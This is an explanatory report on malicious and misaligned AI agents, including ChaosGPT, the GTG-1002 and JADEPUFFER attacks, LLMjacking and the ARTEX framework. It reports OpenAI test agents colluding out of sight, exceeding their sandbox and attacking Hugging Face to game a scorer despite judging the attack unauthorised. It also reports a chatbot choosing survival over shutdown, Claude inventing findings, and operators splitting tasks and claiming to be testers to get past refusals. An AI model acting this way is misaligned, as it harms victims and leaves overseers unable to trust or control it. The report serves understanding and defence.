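# Deliberately malicious AI agents: who builds them, what they can do and what stops them

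## What is a deliberately malicious agent, and what did the first one do?

A deliberately malicious AI agent is an AI system that people build, adapt or run to cause harm, and that works towards that harm by itself over many steps. The first to become widely known was ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an experimental program the goal of destroying humanity, let it run, and put a recording on YouTube. Its only result was some posts on Twitter. People have since built agents with narrower aims, mainly extortion and espionage, and some have done real damage.

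ChaosGPT remains the easiest case to learn from. Its builder showed the program's working step by step, and later agents have the same parts.

### The parts of an agent

A chatbot answers one message and then waits for the next. At the end of March 2023, a game developer named Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model keep working without waiting for another message. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published that April, the user supplies only a high-level goal, and the model writes a step-by-step plan and carries it out. ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT.

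Any such agent is built around a model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. Accounts differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder gave the more specific account, reporting in *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* that ChaosGPT ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface for developers. Futurism linked it to an attempt to make the newer GPT-4 autonomous.

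A model on its own only produces text, and the software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into action. The scaffold prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, reports the result to the model, and repeats. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport summarizes this cycle as "Ask → Act → Report".

The goal is ordinary text. ChaosGPT's builder typed in a name, a character ("destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI") and a list of aims. The Quint, in *There's an AI Bot Named ChaosGPT*, gave all five:

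- destroy humanity
- establish global dominance
- cause chaos and destruction
- control humanity through manipulation
- attain immortality

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold has to provide memory by including earlier information in later requests. Auto-GPT did this by writing notes to files and reading them back. Its tools, the actions the scaffold could perform for the model, were browsing the web, reading and writing files, running code, and exchanging messages with other GPT agents.

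Auto-GPT normally paused so that the user could approve each action. ChaosGPT's builder turned off these pauses by choosing "continuous mode", despite an on-screen warning that the program could then "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

### What ChaosGPT did

The video, about 25 minutes long, appeared on 5 April 2023. In each cycle the program printed text under the labels "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism", so viewers could follow how one step led to another. The first plan was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and work out how the weapons might fit into a longer strategy. Under "criticism", the program printed that it would need help from other GPT systems.

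The search turned up the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. A news article offered no obvious way to get a bomb, and the program then reasoned that it first needed power, which it could gain by manipulating people on Twitter. The Decoder noted that the plan was to manipulate people only within the law.

ChaosGPT also failed to recruit an ally. Vice reported in *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) that ChaosGPT started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then drew up a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

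When Vice checked, the agent's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. In the first, it called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence". In the second, it asked what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba. After a week, the first tweet had more than 400 likes and the second more than 160, according to Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes. On 9 April the account began asking internet personalities to join its cause. The video of the experiment drew over 119,000 views in its first week.

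### Why it failed, and what the failure proves

The Center for AI Safety said at the time that agents like ChaosGPT struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes, and that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) added in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that ChaosGPT could not hack computers, or survive and spread.

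A shortage of tools only partly explains this. ChaosGPT could run code and reach the internet, which is most of what a human hacker has. It lacked a model that could break an enormous goal into achievable steps and notice when a step had made no progress. The model is also the easiest part to replace. A builder can keep the goal, the tools and much of the scaffold, and switch to a better model when one comes out.

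Many people took the episode as a joke, and there are good reasons to. A member of Auto-GPT's online chat group posted the video with the comment "This is not funny", but Vice's reporter disagreed in print. Jokes about the end of the world were common among Auto-GPT's users. According to a reader commenting on *On AutoGPT*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the task that users most often tried first was "make paperclips", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world. Nothing in the published accounts shows that ChaosGPT's builder wanted anyone hurt, and on this reading the experiment showed only that a chatbot in 2023 could search the web and post tweets.

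Hendrycks and colleagues saw ChaosGPT as a warning, less because of the program itself than because somebody had given it those instructions, and they expected more advanced versions soon. The Center for AI Safety connected the case to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious of them decides for everyone. If an AI capable of severe harm is ever built, one person asking it to cause that harm would be enough. Mowshowitz answered the old question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity by saying that people are going to tell it to. The timing supports this view better than anything the agent did, since the ChaosGPT video went up only six days after Auto-GPT became public.

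The two readings can both be right. The joke reading is plainly correct about what the agent could do in 2023. The warning is about what people will ask agents to do, and the builder's joking intent is little comfort there, because a capable agent would receive the same instruction either way. Still, the warning claims somewhat more than the case supports. ChaosGPT's builder could reasonably expect nothing to happen, so typing "destroy humanity" into it does not show a willingness to give that goal to an agent that might succeed. ChaosGPT does show that people will try such a goal as soon as trying is easy and looks harmless. Whether they would do so with a dangerous agent depends on who else has access and how many of those people mean it.

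### Few successors with the same goal

Later agents with an openly destructive goal are hard to find, and the nearest documented cases are weaker than they sound. *RogueGPT* (2024) describes tests in which researchers used 158 words of instructions to give a customised version of ChatGPT a purely selfish ethics. They then gave it a scenario in which humans would shut it down in two months and exterminating them was the only way to survive. The chatbot chose its own survival in its answer and wrote a detailed plan, but it had no means of carrying it out. The researchers were testing how easily a few sentences could override a chatbot's restraints.

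*“Evil” AI bots plot “total human extinction” and the end of humanity* (Gwilliam, February 2026) reported on Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and reply to one another. A bot that described itself as "evil" had published a manifesto calling for the eradication of humanity. This case did involve an agent, but the documented act was again a piece of writing, and neither case went further than ChaosGPT did three years earlier.

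### A definition by intent

An AI agent is deliberately malicious if someone builds, adapts or runs it in order to cause harm, whatever tone it takes and however little it achieves. The definition depends on the purpose of the people behind the agent because a test based on extinction manifestos would cover only a few, mostly harmless agents. ChaosGPT qualifies because of its assigned goals, although it is a borderline case if its builder only wanted an audience.

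Projects of this sort come in three kinds:

- **Agents with an openly destructive goal.** Harm is the stated end, as with ChaosGPT.
- **Agents built for crime or espionage.** Their operators want money, access or secrets, and accept the harm to victims as the way to get them.
- **Security-testing tools turned to attack.** An agentic offensive framework is a ready-made scaffold for automated hacking, which its authors usually publish so that companies can test their own defences. Pointed at a system whose owner has not agreed, the same software becomes a weapon. The malice here lies with the user, and the original author may have had none.

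Researchers writing in the World Economic Forum's *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016) predicted that many groups with varying competence would purposely create malicious AI, including militaries, governments, corporations seeking monopoly by illegal means, and hackers.

Much malicious use of AI involves no agent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has case studies of romance scams and covert influence operations that the company found among its own users. A fraudster who has a chatbot draft love letters is misusing a model, but a person still has to request and send each letter. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, sorts attackers' use of AI into writing malicious code, scaling up criminal operations, and hunting for software flaws. A person can do all of these with a chatbot's help.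 They become work for an agent when the operator also leaves the sequence of steps to the AI.

The requirement of intent also excludes some alarming work. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, September 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a badly behaved model to study how bad it could get. The project was not malicious, because the builders did not want to cause harm.

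The definition is hard to apply because nobody can see intent on a network. A company under attack sees connections, commands and stolen files, but an authorised tester and a thief who run the same framework can look identical until someone finds out whether the owner gave permission.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Agents can also do serious damage against the wishes of the people who run them. AI researchers call this behaviour misaligned, because the agent pursues something other than what its operators intended. A serious example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

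OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. For these tests, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and gave them a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own closed-off virtual computer. Some of the exercises were very hard or impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

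Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages on a shared internal system, and they reached the internet. The evaluation group METR, whose investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI, reconstructed the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

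The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the automated scorer that would grade their answers. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they inferred from a published paper that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the operation gained them nothing. Some of the agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway.

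OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Commentators have argued over whether this means the models "went rogue". Newport blamed the company, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give a model hacking tools and let it run for days unwatched. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, considered the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is nearing catastrophically dangerous levels. Neither position makes OpenAI's project malicious, because the company wanted its agents to hack only a test target.

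The distinction matters because the operator of a misaligned agent is the person best placed to stop it and usually wants to, whereas the operator of a malicious agent is the adversary. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Within two days the company had traced the activity, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement, and it went on to lock away the model's weights. An operator who had wanted the break-in would have hidden the activity, kept using the model and tried again.

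The July agents also differed from deliberately malicious ones in their goals, since they were trying to pass a test. This fits METR's *June 2026 progress report*, published shortly before the incident, which found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A malicious builder can give an agent that goal directly, as ChaosGPT's builder did. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also distinguished people who build a dangerous AI on purpose from people who produce one by accident, and judged the deliberate route the fastest.

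The two have skill in common, since an agent that can break into a company to look up a marking scheme could also do it for a ransom. Axios highlighted the role of the missing safeguards in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Who controls those safeguards depends on where the model runs.

### Who runs the model

A malicious project can get its model in two main ways, and most countermeasures work on only one of them.

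According to The Decoder, ChaosGPT used a provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it. The scaffold ran on the user's computer, but at every step it had to send text to OpenAI and wait for a reply. A provider can therefore see the requests, train its model to refuse some of them, and close the account. Refusals alone are unreliable. If The Decoder is right about the model, GPT-3.5 both pursued ChaosGPT's goals and, as the second agent, declined to help with them. But the provider has another chance to intervene each time the agent sends a request, because every request passes through its servers.

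With an open-weight model, nobody is in that position. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone can download them and run the model on any hardware they choose. Many writers loosely call such models open-source. The developer does not see what users ask and cannot take back copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as another commenter on *On AutoGPT* pointed out in 2023. Bengio expected that any hacker would soon be able to add their own instructions to such models, for purposes from petty fraud to genocide, though he thought the models of that time were too weak for genocide.

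Running a large model oneself takes expensive computers, which leave a different kind of trace. Many users therefore rent, and some companies sell access to open-weight models that they host. These providers can ban a customer, but the ban is less effective because the customer can use the same model through a competitor or run it at home. Stolen access also makes abusers harder to identify, because the account that a provider sees may belong to a victim.

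Hendrycks and colleagues based their recommendations on this divide in 2023. They wanted the most dangerous systems to be available only through controlled cloud services with know-your-customer checks, in which the seller first verifies each customer's identity. They asked developers to show that a model posed minimal risk of catastrophic harm before releasing it openly, since afterwards there is no customer to check. They also suggested restricting access to computing power, which could affect users of both hosted and open models. The balance between the two routes is shifting. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many models from other developers, including open ones, would soon match the capabilities its agents had shown at Hugging Face.

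## What have criminals' and governments' agents done?

The best-documented malicious agents since ChaosGPT come from five cases. Two ran on Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2025. The cloud security company Sysdig recorded two more in the spring and summer of 2026, and the security company Symantec captured the fifth that summer. How much is known about each case depends on what the observer could see. Anthropic runs the model, so it saw what the operators asked for. Sysdig saw commands arriving at a machine under attack, but not the model that wrote them. Symantec obtained an agent's full instructions but never saw it carry them out.

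### GTG-2002: data theft and extortion

In the summer of 2025, a criminal whom Anthropic tracks under the code name GTG-2002 extorted organisations using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Claude Code is a ready-made scaffold that lets the model read files, write programs and run commands on a computer. These abilities are as useful for breaking into computers as for developing software.

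Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes an operator who used an AI agent to target at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The operator stole data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The agent took part in the break-ins, chose which data to copy, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

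According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), humans "remained very much in the loop directing operations", and the intruder started from compromised remote-access connections into the victims' networks.

In August, Anthropic called the criminal's use of AI unprecedented, but by November it was citing the same campaign as a less autonomous precedent for a new one. Both descriptions fit the facts, since an agent can choose the files while a person directs each intrusion. But "autonomous" in such reports often means only that the agent acted more independently than in the previous case.

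### GTG-1002: espionage against about 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a new case, GTG-1002, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving its reasons. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

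The attackers had built their own scaffold around Claude Code. A person typed in a target and told Claude that the operators worked for security firms and were testing defences. The scaffold broke the attack into small jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no copy had the larger plan. The copies mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Most of their tools were free security programs that anyone can download. Claude also kept notes, so that work could resume after several days or pass to another operator.

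The most repeated figure from this case is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic estimated it from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person. The percentage refers to "tactical" work, meaning the technical steps of the intrusion. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, approved the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take.

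Anthropic's account gives two examples of how little time a person spent directing the agent. In one, the agent took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the attack. In the other, the agent spent two to six hours going through a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the total time was at most about 14% in each example, based on the longest human time and the shortest agent time.

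Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) describes this as a "thin layer of supervisory human control", and the security company expects attackers to need it less and less. The operators spent little time supervising, but they made every decision to escalate and could catch the agent's many mistakes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

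Anthropic reported that the attackers stole user credentials and sensitive operational data, and it found signs that they had passed lasting access to other teams. It did not name the victims or quantify the loss.

State-linked operators kept using Claude afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to the news site CyberScoop.

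### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

On 10 May 2026, an attacker broke into a server running marimo, a programming notebook for data work, through a known flaw. The attacker copied cloud credentials from the server, used them to fetch a key to a second machine, and from there copied an internal database. Sysdig recorded the commands, and its head of threat research, Michael Clark, called this the first intrusion his team had captured that was driven by an AI agent.

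Speed alone would not show that, because ordinary attack scripts are fast too. The question for Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, was whether someone had written the commands beforehand or a model was composing them as it went. He gives four reasons for the second answer:

- The attacker requested particular tables from the database although nothing on the machine identified the application behind it. The list looked like a guess at a well-known AI program, and included a table which that program does not have.
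- A remark in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands while they were arriving in quick succession from six internet addresses.
- The commands trimmed and divided their output in ways that help another program read it and do little for a person at a screen.
- Later commands reused passwords and names that earlier ones had turned up.

A careful programmer could produce any one of these, so the argument depends on finding them all together. This is reasonable, but the recording that best supports it covers only the last 113 seconds. Before that, there was a 48-minute gap between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. A person may well have done that, and may also have carried out the original break-in.

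Alger (2026) later reported in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* that AI had driven the entire attack, but Clark claims only that an agent carried out the phase after the break-in. Clark wrote that the whole attack took under an hour, but the times in his report add up to about 69 minutes, so The Hacker News (2026) was more accurate in reporting a little over an hour.

Clark summarized the case modestly: "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, the model or the owner of the database. The Chinese remark is poor evidence of the attacker's nationality, since a model can write Chinese for an operator anywhere.

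### JADEPUFFER: ransomware without a working ransom

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. In late June 2026, Sysdig observed an operation it named JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026) judged it to be the first known extortion attack that a language model drove "end-to-end".

The agent broke into a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, through a flaw that had been public for over a year. It searched the server for passwords and keys, then connected to a second machine that held a company's production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

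The agent's handling of failure is the best evidence that a model was choosing the steps. When the agent created an administrator account for itself and could not log in, it tested two possible causes, deleted the account and built it again by a different method. It sent the corrected program 31 seconds after the failed login, and Clark argues that a person would need much longer to find the fault and write the fix. The agent sent more than 600 such programs, many with comments explaining their purpose. In one comment it labelled databases "High-ROI", meaning high return on investment. The agent also read ordinary prose on the target and acted on its meaning, which a fixed script could not have done.

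This is stronger evidence than Sysdig had in May, because it covers a longer chain of actions and several separate recoveries from errors. A human could still have been supervising. In GTG-1002, people approved the important steps, but Anthropic could see this only because it ran the model. A command looks the same on a victim's machine whether or not anyone approved it.

Sysdig does not claim that the agent acted without people. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a human "still set up and pointed the operation", supplied the servers behind it and chose the victim. The agent also had the database's master password from the start. Sysdig does not know where the password came from, and CyberScoop took this as a sign that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. "End-to-end" therefore covers the attack from the break-in to the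 ransom note, but not the choice of victim or part of the access, which are a large share of a ransomware criminal's job.

Even so, some accounts left out the human operator entirely. *The Signs Were There*, by the security company Trend Micro, lists what a person normally does in a ransomware attack, including picking the target, and says that in this one "no one did". CyberScoop reported evidence that the attack used several models, but the detail it gives is that the agent collected access keys for several AI companies, and those keys were among the things it stole. Clark could not see how the operator had configured the agent, and Sysdig has not identified the model it used.

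The agent did real damage to the database but badly botched the extortion. It generated an encryption key, printed it once and never stored it, so Clark concluded that the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The agent was reading its programs' output, so a copy of the key might survive in the operator's logs, but nothing in the attack relied on that. According to a comment in the code, the attacker had already backed up the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

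The payment address is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which a model could easily have reproduced from its training text, but it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark leaves open whether the model made it up or the operator supplied it. Trend Micro treats the address as a placeholder and concludes that the operation could not have produced a payout. Its evidence is that the address appears in the documentation, which Clark also knew, so it remains unclear who owns the wallet. Trend Micro still seems right that the operation as a whole was closer to destruction than to working extortion.

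The operator came back in July, after Sysdig's first report. According to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the agent entered the same Langflow server and tried to install a ransomware program built to target AI models and training data. The download failed, and the agent spent the next five and a half minutes writing and revising scripts to get the program running another way. The new program locked its key so that the operator could later release it, which fixed the main defect of the first attack. The ransom note gave the same contact address, and there was again no sign of stolen data.

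It is doubtful that the second attack hurt anyone. Sysdig reports no count of encrypted files. Clark also mentions text "planted" for the agent to find and a file the agent saved "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it. Researchers usually use such language for a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. If the Langflow server was one, the only victim so far is the owner of the database attacked in June. Clark told CyberScoop before the July attack that Sysdig had seen no other victims.

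### Skynet and the theft of computing power

Symantec's case began with a honeypot, a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's software connected to it and sent its complete working instructions, which were apparently meant for a real model to follow. They included a mode called "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, in which the model was to act without asking permission. Symantec published its findings on 21 October.

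Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Unlike the agents in the earlier cases, it was designed to find its own victims by searching the internet for vulnerable systems. It would then break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

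Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the honeypot never executed the attacker's tools, so none of this is a record of what the agent did. The 100,000 steps are only a limit written in Skynet's text, and ChaosGPT's text was also ambitious. Skynet's deserves to be taken more seriously because it came with specific tools for achievable crimes. It is unknown whether any model could have kept to the task for even a few hundred steps. Symantec considered none of the individual techniques new, but thought that combining them in one agent lowers the skill a criminal needs.

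The capture does establish that the operators meant to use other people's models. Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024. It means running one's own tasks on someone else's AI model, through either a company's badly secured server or a stolen key to a paid account. The agent's scaffold stays on a machine that the attacker controls and sends its requests to any such model that responds. The agent then attacks other victims, who may have no connection with the model's owner.

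Attackers who use a company's own server take up its processing time, and those who use a stolen key leave its owner to pay the provider's fee for every request. An agent may call the model thousands of times, so this can save attackers considerable money. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, cites Sysdig's 2024 worst-case estimate of $46,000 a day for a single victim, which was calculated rather than taken from an actual bill.

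The attacker also gains anonymity, because any account that a provider could close belongs to the victim. GTG-1002's operators lost their accounts when Anthropic caught them, whereas Skynet's operators could have moved to the next exposed server.

Clark cites a survey that found about 175,000 openly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models that doesn't require a password unless the owner adds one. Many presumably run small models that would be poor at hacking, but attackers are already trying them out. In June 2026 Sysdig watched someone use such a server for about eight hours to develop an automated hacking agent, then return two days later with an improved version. All of the targets were practice systems on private networks, so the only plainly illegal act was the theft of computing power. Clark considers the person's intentions unclear.

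LLMjacking can expose the attacker's plans. A model cannot plan an attack without being given the goal, so the agent has to send its instructions to a stranger's machine. Symantec and Sysdig both learned what they know from requests sent this way.

### Which work people kept

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | Operator and model | What the agent decided | What people did | Known harm | Source |
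|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, summer 2025 | A criminal; Claude | Which data to steal, how much to demand | Directed the intrusions | Theft and extortion, at least 17 organisations targeted | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | A Chinese state group, according to Anthropic; Claude | How to break in, which data had value | Chose targets, approved each escalation, checked results | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic |
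| Intrusion of 10 May 2026 | Unknown; unknown | Where to look and what to copy after the break-in | Unknown, possibly the break-in itself | One database copied | Clark |
| JADEPUFFER, June and July 2026 | An unidentified criminal; unknown | The steps from break-in to ransom note, and how to fix errors | Chose the victim, supplied servers and probably a password | One company's records and databases destroyed | Clark and CyberScoop |
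| Skynet, summer 2026 | Unknown; any model it could hijack | Everything including the targets, if it had run | Wrote the instructions and tools | None observed | Markovic and Poireault |

Agents first took over the technical steps in the middle of an attack, which used to need the most training. These steps suit an agent because each one gives quick feedback, such as whether a password works. People still chose the targets and arranged the servers, and in the espionage case they judged whether the results were valuable. The JADEPUFFER case suggests why the end of an attack is harder to hand over to an agent. The agent could repair a failed login in half a minute because the failure was visible at once. But a lost key would become a problem only when a victim tried to pay, and nothing during the attack would have alerted the agent to it.

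Attackers can also use agents to develop their tools. Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker whom the security company found in a customer's network in May 2026. About a dozen agents were writing malicious software and testing it against well-known security products, including Sophos's own. They produced nearly 80 components, which the operator later used to steal data and deploy ransomware. The agents' part of the attack was over before the ransomware ran, so they carried out a smaller share of the intrusion than in the JADEPUFFER case. But this operator did steal data, while JADEPUFFER's, as far as anyone can show, got nothing.

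### Cases that were not what they seemed

Counts of malicious agents based on headlines will be too high, because they include programs that were never used in an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported a program called PromptLock, which became known as "AI-powered ransomware". Trend Micro explains that it was an academic proof of concept and never ran against a real victim. The program could do roughly what that name suggests, so an analyst who had only the file could not tell whether it was a research prototype or a criminal's tool.

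LameHug is another early entry on such lists. Trend Micro describes it as the first malicious software known to get commands from a live AI model. It was a real tool for stealing data, but a human operated it, so it was at most a partial step towards an agent.

Automated databases also add errors. The AI-generated text of OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) attributes "significant financial and operational harm" to JADEPUFFER's July attack. Sysdig had estimated that rebuilding a destroyed model might cost $75,000 to $500,000, but it had not reported that anyone lost one. The OECD warns readers not to take these entries as its official view, but a researcher adding up the incidents in its monitor would still count this one as serious.

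Honeypot figures also need to be read with care. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were simple probes for reachable models, stolen keys and exposed settings, and the Skynet case came from only one set of instructions.

### Who supplies the evidence

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from companies with something to sell. Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks on cloud systems, and its reports recommend that kind of detection. Trend Micro's article on JADEPUFFER ends with a list of its own products, and Palo Alto Networks follows its analysis of GTG-1002 with a pitch for its platform. Anthropic's interest is more mixed, because it had to admit that its product had broken into companies, but it used the occasion to argue that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence.

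A commercial interest does not make a report false, and not all the companies have played up the threat. Anthropic volunteered that Claude had invented results, which weakens the more dramatic reading of its own case. Expel, which also sells security services, urged calm about JADEPUFFER in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

A better test is how much an outsider can check. Sysdig published timestamps and fragments of the attackers' code, so a reader can find the missing nine minutes in the May case or question who owned the Bitcoin wallet. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 gives no technical traces that another company could look for in its own records, so the 80 to 90% figure and the attribution to China rest on Anthropic's word. Even for JADEPUFFER, the security company Brandefense (2026) pointed out that all the information came from a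 single vendor's research team and that no government agency had confirmed it.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said the examples in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. An agent that repeated last year's methods against small businesses would therefore be less likely to appear in such a report, however many victims it had.

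## How many such projects are there, and why do they persist?

Five cases cannot show how common malicious agents are, or whether stopping one reduces the total. One view is that the population persists, so shutting down a single project leaves the number of projects about the same. Testing this requires a way to count projects and an example of one that was withdrawn. A hacking program called ARTEX was withdrawn, and several companies have tried to count its copies.

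### The release and withdrawal of ARTEX

ARTEX is a ready-made scaffold for hacking with AI agents. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, puts the release in August and describes the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said the tool was only for authorised security testing.

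A user types a goal in ordinary language into a web console. ARTEX turns the goal into commands, and several specialised agents carry them out. The user has to connect a model because ARTEX doesn't include one. The FBI listed Claude and GPT among the options, but Chinese models were the most common on the copies that attackers controlled, especially DeepSeek's "Flash" models. The FBI attributed this choice to the models' low cost, adequate skill and lack of visible guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing (authorised break-ins).

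Malicious campaigns began within weeks, by August at the latest according to the FBI. In early October the security company CrowdStrike publicly linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions. On 8 October the developer posted a statement that malicious users had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes, and removed the code from GitHub. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that future versions would be closed source, meaning the public could not read or copy their code.

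By then other people had copies. GitHub lets any user copy a public project into their own account, and the copy, called a fork, survives if the original disappears. Somebody posted an English translation of ARTEX the day it was withdrawn. The original had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in its first ten weeks. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500, and users had forked it more than 6,900 times. The FBI also found mirrors, archived copies and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO.

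### What attackers did with it

In its alert of 13 November, the FBI listed victims in ten industries, from banking and government to healthcare and law. The attackers in South Korea, who wanted money, took personal information about some 67,000 people. In some intrusions, the attackers gained administrator-level access in under three hours from first targeting an organisation.

The three-hour figure is for the faster attacks by one group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blames this group for an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as conceding that most of the group's attempts failed,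 though the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations".

Other groups soon used the same software. India's computer emergency team warned on 4 November that attackers it calls Crafty Falcon were targeting financial and cryptocurrency firms with ARTEX and two similar frameworks. Amazon described a group that stole keys to paid AI accounts, a practice known as LLMjacking, and then ran its agents at the account holders' expense to hunt for more keys.

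It is less clear how much the agents did by themselves. The security company Huntress had its own recordings from the ConnectWise attack. Its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes scripted tools steered by a human operator, which Huntress considers consistent with Microsoft's account. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, found that ARTEX agents could run large attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars. The agents also failed often and reported successes that had not happened. Such false reports also slowed down the operators of GTG-1002.

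### Did attackers enter 2,250 organisations?

Two versions of the FBI's alert differ on what its largest number counts. The text dated 13 November says the ConnectWise compromise gave "access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a shared cloud service such as Microsoft 365. A reprint from 19 November, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes "attempted sign-ins" to the same number of tenants.

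The second version is almost certainly the correction, because it is later and fits what Microsoft published. The FBI cites the same source for the tenant figure as for the three-hour figure, which came from Microsoft. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's researchers as writing that the group used ARTEX to "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* also took this to mean attempts.

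At that speed, the agents could try every tenant once in less than a minute. The figure therefore measures how many organisations the attackers tried to enter. The number they actually entered is smaller and unpublished. The FBI appears to have changed the sentence without announcing it, so people will probably keep repeating the wrong version.

### Counting consoles

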